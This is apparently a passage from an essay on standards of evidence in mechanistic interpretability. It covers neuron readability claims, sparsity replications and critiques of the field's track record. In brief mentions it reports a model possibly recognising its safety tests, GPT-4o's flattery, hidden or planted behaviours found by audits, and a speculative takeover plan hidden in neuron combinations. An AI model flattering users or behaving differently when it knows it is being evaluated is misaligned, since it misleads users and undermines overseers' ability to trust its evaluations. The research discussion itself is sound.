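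Researchers also disagree about whether a network's behaviour has a single correct explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that a network contains an idealised explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers try to extract. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* holds that the best description depends on its purpose. In practice both views require much the same evidence, because anyone who claims to have found the true mechanism has to rule out the alternatives. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have also proposed choosing between explanations by simplicity and other "explanatory virtues", but these do not always favour one explanation, as the network with routes A and B showed.

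Lin and Liu disagree with Lan and colleagues about how binding the standards should be. Lin and Liu want conferences to adopt theirs now. Lan and colleagues prefer minimal guidelines that change with experience, and warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. Lin and Liu recognise that authors might fill the required section with standard phrases. They want reviewers to distinguish those from real assumptions and tests, but reviewers who know the methods well enough to do that may not need the checklist.

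### Nine questions for a paper

The proposals and the evidence from re-tests can be combined into one list of questions. Each question applies to some of the five kinds of claim, which range from "a property can be read off the activations" to "the finding helps someone do something".

| Question | Claims that need it |
|---|---|
| What exactly is the claim, and for which model and inputs? | All |
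| Does the result beat a suitable control, such as a random network or direction? | All |
| Does it hold on new data, including every kind of data the claim covers? | All |
| Is the code available, and does it give the reported numbers? | All |
| Does changing the component change the behaviour as expected? | The model uses the property; these components suffice; this is the whole mechanism |
| Which other explanations fit, and what rules them out? | The same three, and above all the whole mechanism |
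| Does the explanation account for the model's errors? | This is the whole mechanism |
| Did the authors make a surprising prediction before they tested it? | This is the whole mechanism, and any claim about untried conditions |
| Does the method beat the simplest baseline, given equal effort? | The finding helps someone do something |

A weak claim can be rigorous without passing every test. If researchers say only that nine attention heads suffice to classify template reviews, they need to show that the heads work without the rest of the network. They don't need to show that no other nine heads would work, or that the circuit makes the same mistakes as the model. If they claim to have found the whole mechanism, both points matter. The IOI circuit would not support that stronger claim because it doesn't reproduce most of the model's errors, although Wang and colleagues' prediction about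 repeated names held up.

A claim of usefulness needs different tests. An engineer doesn't need a causal test to rely on a probe that flags wrong verdicts on new reviews better than a word list does, at similar cost. But without one, the engineer can't claim that the probe detects the information that causes those verdicts.

When code is missing, readers cannot check most of the other answers, including how many examples the authors used and whether they ran the control they describe. Neither missing code nor working code settles whether a result is true.

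### Early exploration

Applying all nine questions to every early idea would slow research and discourage people from sharing ideas. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses. Lan and colleagues also think the field benefited from its informal start. Radford and colleagues, for example, found their sentiment neuron without setting out to test for one.

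Suppose a researcher reads the passages that most strongly activate each of 200 autoencoder features and finds three features that seem to respond to irony. This is worth publishing if the researcher says how many features they examined, shows some of the failures and calls the labels guesses. The next study should test the guesses on new passages, because they were based on the original ones, which would probably seem to confirm them.

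The exemption depends on what the authors conclude. If they state in the abstract that the model detects irony with three features, they have made a causal claim and need evidence for it, even if they call the work preliminary in the rest of the paper. Others who cite the guesses as established facts need the same evidence.

### Rewriting a claim about sentiment

The invented claim "a probe with 90% accuracy shows that the model computes sentiment" doesn't specify the model, the layer or the type of text. It also describes what the model does, but the evidence is about what a probe can read. This mismatch is in the table of failure modes.

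The 90% figure also needs context. Sentiment probes on a trained BERT were not significantly better than probes on randomised copies. Even an accurate probe may be detecting the length of the review or information that the model doesn't use.

If the probe was tested on reviews it had not seen, its accuracy alone supports this version: "A linear probe on layer 6 of this model classified new film reviews as favourable or unfavourable with 90% accuracy. We did not test whether this depends on training or whether the model uses the information." The authors could claim more with further evidence:

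| Further result (invented) | Claim it would support |
|---|---|
| Probes on 20 randomised copies reach at most 84% | Training made the sentiment of these reviews easier to read from layer 6 |
| Removing the probe's direction lowers the model's own accuracy from 90% to 65%, and removing random directions of similar size barely changes it | The model uses information along this direction when it classifies these reviews |
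| The probe catches more of the model's wrong verdicts on new reviews than a word-count classifier does | The probe is a better monitor for this task than counting words |

None of these results shows that the model computes sentiment in its layers. Showing that would require comparing the trained layers with random layers that receive the same word embeddings, then using interventions to trace how particular components compute sentiment from the words.

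## A case examined: the claim that most neurons have one readable meaning

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders largely because single neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, challenged that view in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argued that people can now understand most neurons without first training a second network to untangle them.

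Cammarata had helped create the view he was attacking. He co-wrote *Zoom In*, the 2020 paper that presented the field's best-known polysemantic neuron, and he started the OpenAI project that tried to explain neurons with GPT-4 in 2023. He called the new essay a working hypothesis. His employer, Goodfire, has a commercial stake in the answer, since its core product, according to Longterm Wiki, is a programming interface for interpreting models. That stake is a good reason to want independent checks, but it isn't a flaw in the argument.

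### The cat-and-car neuron

The neuron is unit 4e:55 of InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014. It activates on cats' faces and the fronts of cars, a mixture that looked arbitrary. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with a car seen at an angle. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he told MIT Technology Review he saw this in about five seconds, after thousands of hours of studying the model.

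The new reading fits images that "cats and cars" leaves out, such as fox faces, V-shaped flames, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, all of which activate the neuron. Round shapes suppress it. On 30 October, Cammarata revised the essay to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. So the old description was incomplete rather than false. A researcher could test how much of the activation depends on shape alone by showing the network cats posed with no visible V, and V shapes cut from plain paper.

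*Zoom In* also described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata and his co-author Chris Olah interpreted this as superposition. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads the combination, and that to his knowledge nobody has published another example of such a circuit. If he is right, the original example does not show superposition, though networks may still overlap features in other ways.

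He blames much of what is still hard to interpret in InceptionV1 on its design and on weak tools. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had seemed interpretable. When he trained a version of the same size on the same data, but with later improvements to the architecture, he judged 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

### Recursive generalization

Cammarata attributes most neurons that still look mixed to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts responding during training to things related to what it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the neuron after training might conclude that it had two unrelated meanings.

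Neurons would develop differently under superposition, because the things that share a neuron would be unrelated and nobody could explain why it responded to that pair and not another. Researchers can therefore compare the two explanations by following neurons through training. Cammarata did this with the least readable neurons he could find in a retrained InceptionV1, and reports that they expanded to respond to related things.

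People can connect almost any two things with enough effort, which weakens this evidence. Some of Cammarata's connections are easy to check. In one language model, he found a neuron that was active on "pr", on strings of encoded web addresses and on some Bengali text. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words there too. Other connections depend more on judgement, and Cammarata both proposed the explanation and judged whether each neuron fitted it.

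### Why 90% cannot be compared with 1.7%

The essay reports a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. The audit counted the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation as separate "poles", because a neuron may respond to one thing with positive values and another with negative ones. The essay's most widely repeated number is Cammarata's estimate that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. He estimates that about 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the other 2–4%.

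His 2023 project had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Zvi Mowshowitz warned in his newsletter, thezvi, that the two percentages are not directly comparable as measures of progress. The earlier project studied GPT-2 XL, a much older model, with weaker tools, and counted whole neurons rather than separate poles. If each pole of a neuron had an independent 90% chance of having one main job, only 81% of neurons would have one at both poles (0.9 × 0.9).

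Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a closer comparison. Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning, with a sampling error of about four percentage points either way. Since the model is the same, the rise from 1.7% must come from better tools, a different definition of success, or both. Separating these would require scoring the new explanations by the 2023 measure.

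Cammarata acknowledges in a footnote how much the definition matters. The result changes with how far an auditor looks into weak activations. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for instance, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. When he looked more closely at small samples and considered only strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He thinks a single score is a rough guide at best, and says he kept one because early reviewers felt lost without it.

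### What the reactions were about

Some readers responded mainly to what the essay might mean for AI safety. Dean W. Ball of OpenAI wrote that its publication might be "one of the most important single days in deep learning history". Roon, an anonymous OpenAI employee, expected people to remember it as a major moment in science. Evžen Wybitul joked that people outside interpretability were greeting it as the second coming, while interpretability researchers were calling it fine. Ball was more careful in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, writing that Cammarata might be wrong, or might be right about the neurons but wrong about the implications.

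IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that Nanda found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thought Cammarata had defined a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of the examples still looked polysemantic to him. Cammarata recommends that researchers not split up a neuron with two or three meanings, because the network may have grouped those meanings for their similarity. An auditor who rejected that rule would get a figure lower than 90% from the same activations.

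Nanda also repeated his doubt that researchers can guarantee a complete picture. In the Hindustan Times article's example, a neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks. This would be a problem even if every neuron had exactly one meaning, so it is an objection to relying on neuron descriptions to prove a model safe, not to the audit.

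According to HeadTopics, Steven Boykey Sidley, a visiting professor at Rhodes University, pointed out that the findings hadn't been peer-reviewed. That was a fair reason to wait before accepting them, but it didn't identify a mistake. Nanda's objections are more useful because other researchers can use them to decide what to test.

### The companion paper

Goodfire published a technical paper on 10 November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied the neurons of a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model divides many of its neurons into groups called experts and sends each token (a word or word fragment) to only a few experts.

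The team first tested sparsity, or how few neurons the model needs at a time. Each time the model ran, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%.

Next, they traced what drives each neuron and what later parts of the model do with its output, and grouped these uses into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. Modes are a better basis for counting a neuron's functions than the similarity of the passages that activate it, because they depend partly on how the model uses the neuron. The team concedes that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and in the paper's abstract they refer to a majority without repeating the 90% figure.

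AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, which the team tested in three ways:

- A language model used the description to predict whether a neuron would be active in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text.
- Simulated activations based on the description repaired 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the most that any simulation could repair. This applied to strong activations.
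- The agents wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% figure is the least informative of these. Random text is an easy comparison for a neuron that responds to Colorado, because almost any mention of the state would reveal the answer. An accurate description might also list two unrelated things, so good predictions don't show that a neuron has one meaning. Heap and colleagues had also found that labels for features of random networks can score about as well as labels for features of trained ones. The simulation test is stronger because the description has to help restore the trained model's performance, and a random network has almost no performance to restore.

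All three tests depend on the text researchers use. A description that works on ordinary text may miss a response that only an unusual prompt brings out. A forum critic, testingthewaters (2026), praised Goodfire's work in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* but pointed out that the field began partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

### The same sparsity test on 23 models

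*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), posted on 28 November, reports repeating the sparsity test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It is a forum post, with a longer paper on the team's website, and has not been peer reviewed. The team fixed the permitted rise in loss at Goodfire's 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token.

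Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons in all four families of dense models, which have no separate experts. But the number of neurons they needed still rose:

| Family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
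| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold.

The study also qualifies Goodfire's figure. Goodfire kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts chosen for each token, or 7.8%, but it also kept every neuron in a shared expert that is always active. Counting that expert, it kept about 18% of the active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same limit.

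These results correct the impression that a model uses very few neurons at a time, but they are not evidence about the 90% figure, because sparsity and readability are different properties. A model might need 286,000 neurons for one token, each with a clear meaning, or only ten that nobody can describe. The post's title suggests that it refutes Cammarata, but its text says that the study tests whether models are clean in the sense of being sparse. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test Cammarata's 90% claim.

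The large numbers matter to anyone who hopes to explain everything a model does by reading its neurons, but explaining a single behaviour can take far fewer neurons. In the 2026 conference paper *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that neurons give as sparse a basis for circuits as autoencoder features do. Their work predates Cammarata's essay and independently supports studying neurons directly, whether or not 90% of them have one job.

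### What neurons write, and how they combine

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model adds "John" to the output both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who read only the prompts might call the neuron polysemantic, although it contributes the same name each time.

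They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This supports the general idea that neurons are readable, but it doesn't measure the same thing as Cammarata's 90%, because he counted the jobs of each pole and they counted individual cases. A neuron could do different jobs in different contexts and still pass their test every time.

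*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) also partly tests Nanda's worry about combinations, by searching for groups of neurons that tend to matter on the same prompts. For one common linguistic behaviour, the researchers removed all the neurons in six layers except six and another four that are always on, and this preserved most of the model's prediction. Such groups covered a substantial fraction of prompts but left many unexplained. Researchers can therefore find some combinations that matter, but they cannot be sure they have found the dangerous ones.

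Evidence of practical value is mixed. In the companion study *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked neurons to detect harmful text without training a classifier. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, though the method compared each model with its original version, which an outside auditor may not have.

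### A test of the 90% figure

By the end of November, the claim that short descriptions predict a neuron's strong activations had support from Goodfire's experiments on one model. The 90% figure still rested on a preliminary audit by the people who proposed it. Each of the main claims calls for a different test:

| Claim | Test that could decide it |
|---|---|
| About 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job | Blind labelling by outsiders, with artificial mixtures as controls |
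| Recursive generalization explains most mixed neurons | Following randomly chosen neurons through training, with judges who don't know which links are real |
| Descriptions predict when a neuron is active | Passages that resemble the described ones but don't activate the neuron |
| Reading neurons can reveal dangerous plans | Planted behaviours that depend on unusual combinations of neurons |

Part of the design for testing the 90% figure already exists. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a Tamil language model, describes a blind test of 120 randomly chosen active neurons from each of several models. Without knowing which model each neuron came from, eight AI agents read the passages that activated it and named its function or marked it unclear. The agents read English more reliably than Tamil, which may have made neurons in the Tamil model look less clear than they were.

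A team testing Cammarata's claim could use the same procedure on several hundred poles from Qwen3-32B. It would first have to define "one main job" and decide how weak an activation to include. It should also add fake neurons, each made by mixing passages from two unrelated real ones. If the judges found one main job in 90% of the real poles and 60% of the fakes, Nanda would be right that the definition is too loose. If the figure for the fakes were only 5%, that objection would be much weaker. Human judges could repeat part of the test. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) similarly uses human perception to compare neurons with dictionary features.

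## When a failed result counts against a method, a goal or the field

If outside judges tested Cammarata's 90% figure and got 50%, he would have been wrong about the neurons of one model. A critic might then conclude that reading neurons doesn't work, that nobody can reverse-engineer a large model, or that the field has failed. Each of these conclusions needs a premise that the test doesn't supply.

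### From one result to the whole field

A failed result counts against a method only if the method caused the failure and other competent users would have the same problem. Both conditions hold for autoencoder probes on known concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues tested these probes on 113 datasets and found no average improvement, even when data was scarce or imbalanced.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports that the company's researchers ran into a failure when they tried to reproduce one of their own early results. They had made tables showing that a one-layer language model follows simple rules, for example that "mind" is likely if the current word is "in" and "keep" came earlier. The result depended on small details of how they trained the model. In the best runs, about 25–75% of the entries were readable rules, and the team advised suspicion of any table where less than about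 10% were. Someone who trained one model carelessly and got an unreadable table would therefore have learned little about the method.

Sometimes it is unclear which part of a procedure failed. Heap and colleagues found that labels for sparse autoencoder features scored about as well on random networks as on trained ones. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, one participant relayed other researchers' view that the result is valid but partly due to automatic labelling. Scoring the same autoencoders with a different labelling procedure would help show how much of the problem comes from the labels.

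A method's failure counts against a goal only if no other method can achieve that goal. Autoencoders did poorly at detecting unfamiliar harmful requests, but an ordinary linear probe detected them almost perfectly, so the autoencoders' failure doesn't count against the goal of detecting such requests.

The premise is more plausible for the goal of listing every feature in a model. Anthropic used an autoencoder to extract 13 million features from a version of Claude. Olah pointed out that these included some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude also knows about small coffee shops and street intersections. He estimated that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, which suggests at least a hundred times as many features, or 1.3 billion. He called the missing features a kind of "dark matter" and thought the rarest might never be extracted without a far more efficient method.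 Unless someone finds such a method, or neurons themselves turn out to be a good enough inventory, the limits of autoencoders also limit this goal.

Losing a goal counts against the field only if no other goal justifies the work. Whether one does depends partly on how the field is defined. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, defines the field by its aim of completely specifying a network's computation, perhaps as explicitly as pseudocode. On that definition, a proof that the aim is unreachable would count against the whole field. But the goals that Sharkey and colleagues list include monitoring and editing models, and an engineer can watch for one sign of dangerous reasoning without a complete account of the rest of the network. Their paper has authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other institutions, so it is good evidence of what the field's researchers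 want to do.

The two published versions of Hendrycks and Hiscott's essay show how easily a criticism of a method can become a criticism of the field. On the AI Frontiers website, they write that DeepMind researchers were giving lower priority to sparse autoencoders, which is what the researchers had announced. In the AI Frontiers newsletter, the corresponding sentence says that DeepMind was giving lower priority to mechanistic interpretability.

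Small doubts about each premise add up. A critic who is 70% sure of each of the three premises, assuming the earlier ones are true, can be only about 34% confident (0.7³) that a single failure shows that the field has failed.

### The track-record argument

Hendrycks and Hiscott do not rely on a single failure. They argue that companies and research institutes have spent some 15 years and millions of dollars on interpretability, that new findings have caused brief excitement, and that none "have stood the test of time". They call the returns "roughly nonexistent". An argument from many failures can go further than an argument from one, because if unrelated methods keep failing, a shared goal that is out of reach would explain why. They give five examples:

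| Example | What Hendrycks and Hiscott report | What it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | Neurons respond to unrelated things, and typical images are hard to interpret | The method as a guide to what a neuron detects |
| Saliency maps | Maps barely change when layers are randomised | Some saliency methods, such as guided backpropagation |
| Neurons in BERT | A neuron's apparent meaning changes with the dataset | Labels based on a single dataset |
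| A circuit in Chinchilla | Months of work produced a partial explanation | One circuit, and manual analysis of large models |
| Sparse autoencoders | They did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent | The method for that task |

Two of these failures are narrower than they look. Feature visualisation did help people predict what activates a unit, though ordinary photographs helped more. The essay's caption names guided backpropagation, but its text generalises to all saliency maps. Other saliency methods do produce different maps when researchers randomise the weights. Saliency maps are also an odd example to use against mechanistic interpretability, since Olah coined that term to distinguish his work from them.

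Only the Chinchilla study bears directly on whether people can explain large models. In 2023, DeepMind researchers studied Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and found a group of components involved in one task. The components performed worse when the researchers changed the task's format slightly, so other parts of the model must also have contributed. The study took months of labour, but this is weaker evidence against explaining large models now that AI agents can write and test neuron descriptions automatically. Incomplete explanations are still a problem. For example, the name-completion circuit found in GPT-2 small doesn't reproduce errors that the full model makes.

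Hendrycks and Hiscott chose five disappointments and did not say how many findings they had considered, so we can't tell from their list how often interpretability fails. Their claim that no finding has lasted is also too strong. Wang and colleagues published their account of the name-completion circuit in 2022. Later teams showed that the account was incomplete and that the circuit's score depended on the test, but they also confirmed that the model uses a signal about the repeated name's position. One team used that signal to explain some of the model's mistakes.

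A finding can last without being useful, however, and the claim about returns is harder to answer.

### Improvements credited to interpretability

Potts considers it unfair to say that interpretability hasn't led to improvements, and lists several. The list supports his case only if engineers would have missed these improvements, or found them much later, without studying the models' internals.

- In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus developed an attribution method, which traces a network's output back to parts of its input, and used it to find an image classifier that set a new standard. By Potts's account, the method guided the design. But attribution belongs with saliency maps, outside mechanistic interpretability in the narrow sense. A critic who counts saliency maps among the field's failures should count this classifier among its successes.
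- Register tokens are spare positions in a vision model that hold no part of the image. Researchers added them after noticing abnormally large activations in the background of images. It is hard to see how they would have diagnosed this problem from the model's answers alone.
- The discovery of induction heads led to better designs for state space models, an alternative to transformers. Segerie accepts the connection too. But these heads help a model copy patterns, and engineers could have discovered that a design was bad at copying by testing its outputs.
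- Causal abstraction improved methods for steering models through their activations. This is an improvement to an interpretability technique, so its practical value depends on whether anyone should use the technique. In *AxBench*, prompting steered models better than every internal method tested.

Potts also credits interpretability "in a broad sense" with better ways for models to keep track of word order, which helped them handle much longer texts. His definition includes ad hoc analysis of how networks behave, so almost any improvement that began with someone studying a model counts as a success for interpretability.

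He doesn't apply the definition consistently. Free-form analysis also found the causes of GPT-4o's flattery, but he doesn't count that as a success for interpretability. If free-form analysis counts, he has the success he says is missing, and if not, his list of improvements gets shorter.

Under either definition, "roughly nonexistent" is too strong for improvements to models in general. It was close to right for safety in mid-2025, and Potts agreed that he had no success story to cite. Later that year, Anthropic used steering to expose a flaw in its tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which may count as a success story.

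### Whether the research deserves less money

Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that funders should spend less on mechanistic interpretability and plan as if it will not succeed, though they would not stop the research altogether. This conclusion depends on what the same money would achieve elsewhere, so it is a different kind of claim from saying that the findings are false.

Research that will probably fail can still be a good investment. In a hypothetical example, $10 million spent on interpretability has a 5% chance of preventing a $1 billion loss, so it prevents $50 million of losses on average. The same sum spent on another safety project has a 60% chance of preventing a $50 million loss, an average of $30 million. Interpretability is the better investment here, but it wouldn't be if its chance of success were 2%. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering as an alternative,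 but they don't estimate what more spending on either approach would achieve.

People can take a bleak view of the field's progress and even so call for more funding. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that advanced AI could kill everyone, do both in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to their book. They guess that interpretability is between 1/50th and 1/5,000th as far along as it needs to be to tackle the big problems in AI, but they would still advocate spending a billion dollars on it. Two of their reasons are that proven researchers could readily start work if someone paid them, and that funders can tell good interpretability research from bad more easily than they can in Yudkowsky and Soares's own area. That comparison may be true, but interpretability research is still hard to judge, because convincing results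 have repeatedly turned out to be equally convincing on networks that had learned nothing.

A rough guess on the same page, made in early 2025, is that interpretability had about 0.1% as many people and 0.01% as much funding as work on making AI more capable. Even if these figures are right, interpretability could still displace more effective research, as Hendrycks and Hiscott worry. A field can be tiny compared with the AI industry and still attract too many of the people who work on safety, as Segerie complained.

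### The charge of hubris

Hendrycks and Hiscott also suggest that interpretability gets attention because Anthropic's leaders are enthusiastic about it. Whether that enthusiasm is excessive depends on what those leaders have promised.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei wrote that he would bet strongly on a true "MRI for AI" within 5–10 years. He described it both as a scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings and as a check-up with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, such as tendencies to deceive. The check-up doesn't require the full scan, so an argument that complete understanding is impossible would count against only the full scan. Hendrycks and Hiscott make the related point that a real MRI scan shows which areas of a brain are active but can't trace a thought neuron by neuron.

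Amodei also set Anthropic a nearer target of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. He said he felt "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way". In the same essay, he acknowledged a gap between theory and practical value, and said researchers had found only a small number of the millions of circuits he expects in a model. He thought it was too early for governments to mandate an AI MRI because it wasn't clear what a law should require companies to do. These optimistic forecasts have dates, so people will be able to check them.

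Amodei was less careful about the evidence. He cited the auditing game as a case where interpretability tools helped find a planted flaw, but he didn't mention that the successful teams also had the training data.

Olah has been more cautious. In *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), he described the field's long-term aims as things he hoped would be possible if researchers overcame their present difficulties. A year later, after progress on superposition, he listed five more hurdles, followed by the "final challenge" of understanding the network.

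In *EIS XIII* (2024), Casper accused Anthropic of overselling a new paper on sparse autoencoders and wondered whether the company's research was partly "safety washing", work done to look responsible. He thought the paper contained brilliant experiments but relied on hand-picked examples and did not compare the method with simpler ones. He didn't consider research on autoencoders misguided.

Casper had published ten predictions about what the paper would achieve, each with a probability. Together, the probabilities implied 3.74 successes, and he judged that the paper achieved three. He scored the paper by the difference, −0.74, so it fell short of his expectations by less than one item. His criticism about missing baselines is more important than this score.

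The most extreme claim came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In 2023, it sent the US president a statement about the "black box" nature of AI models, meaning that people can't see the logic behind their conclusions. The firm claimed that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", but didn't specify any. It later made the same claim to the UK Parliament. Both times, it was answering people who wanted safety guidelines, and it said the supposed solution ensured the integrity of open-source models. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, and the programmer John Carmack also signed the statement to the president.

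Researchers rejected the claim. Nanda said almost anyone in machine learning should have known it was false. According to If Anyone Builds It, Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, had made the same claim at a US Senate forum but admitted when pressed that it wasn't true. Carmack called it "clearly incorrect" and said he hadn't proofread what he signed. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no attempt by the firm or the signatories to correct the record with either government.

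Casper thought Anthropic's publicity had contributed to the investors' claim. Readers of his post replied that Anthropic had clearly said the problem was far from solved, and that the investors were to blame. He called these points basically fair, but still expected sentences such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" to mislead the public. The paper containing that sentence appeared after the investors' statement, so it can't have misled them. Earlier publicity may have misled them, but they did not mention Anthropic or any other source in their statement.

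### Mistakes on the defenders' side

Potts treats several objections as a "call to action". When critics claim that nobody can understand neural networks, he concedes that current approaches may fail but is optimistic about finding others. That reply is reasonable once, but if defenders respond to every failure by promising a new method, no result can count against them. They can avoid this by naming the method, saying when they expect it to work and stating what would make them give up. The DeepMind team came close to doing this when it moved its effort away from autoencoders after a disappointing practical test.

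Potts also reminds discouraged colleagues that people once considered neural networks, number theory and information theory obscure and irrelevant. He is right that this is a reason not to dismiss a field out of hand. But he lists only fields that later succeeded and leaves out ridiculed ideas that failed, such as perpetual motion machines. The list would help predict whether interpretability will succeed only if Potts had also counted the failures and shown which group interpretability resembles. Hendrycks and Hiscott's list of five disappointments has the same flaw.

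### Questions to put to a criticism

Potts recommends judging interpretability "claim by claim" instead of dismissing a whole area. Readers can judge critics' claims the same way by asking four questions.

- Which claim does the criticism name? *the pragmatic interpretability trap* names one precisely. It denies that methods which describe activations in words give mechanistic explanations, but it does not call pragmatic work useless. "Interpretability has failed" could refer to a result, a method, a goal or the field.
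- What evidence would change it? Casper published his predictions before he read the paper, so others could check whether his standards had shifted. Hendrycks and Hiscott say that attention should follow the track record, but they do not say what result would improve it.
- Does it represent current work? Four of Hendrycks and Hiscott's five examples date from 2023 or earlier. A critic who says today that single neurons are mostly unreadable has to address Goodfire's experiments with neuron descriptions.
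- Does it hold the alternatives to the same standard? Hendrycks and Hiscott fault autoencoders for losing to a simple baseline, but report successes for representation engineering without comparing it with one. In *AxBench*, steering with a difference in means, a simple method of that kind, did far worse than prompting. External tests need the same scrutiny, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have done well on Anthropic's usual tests partly because it recognised them.
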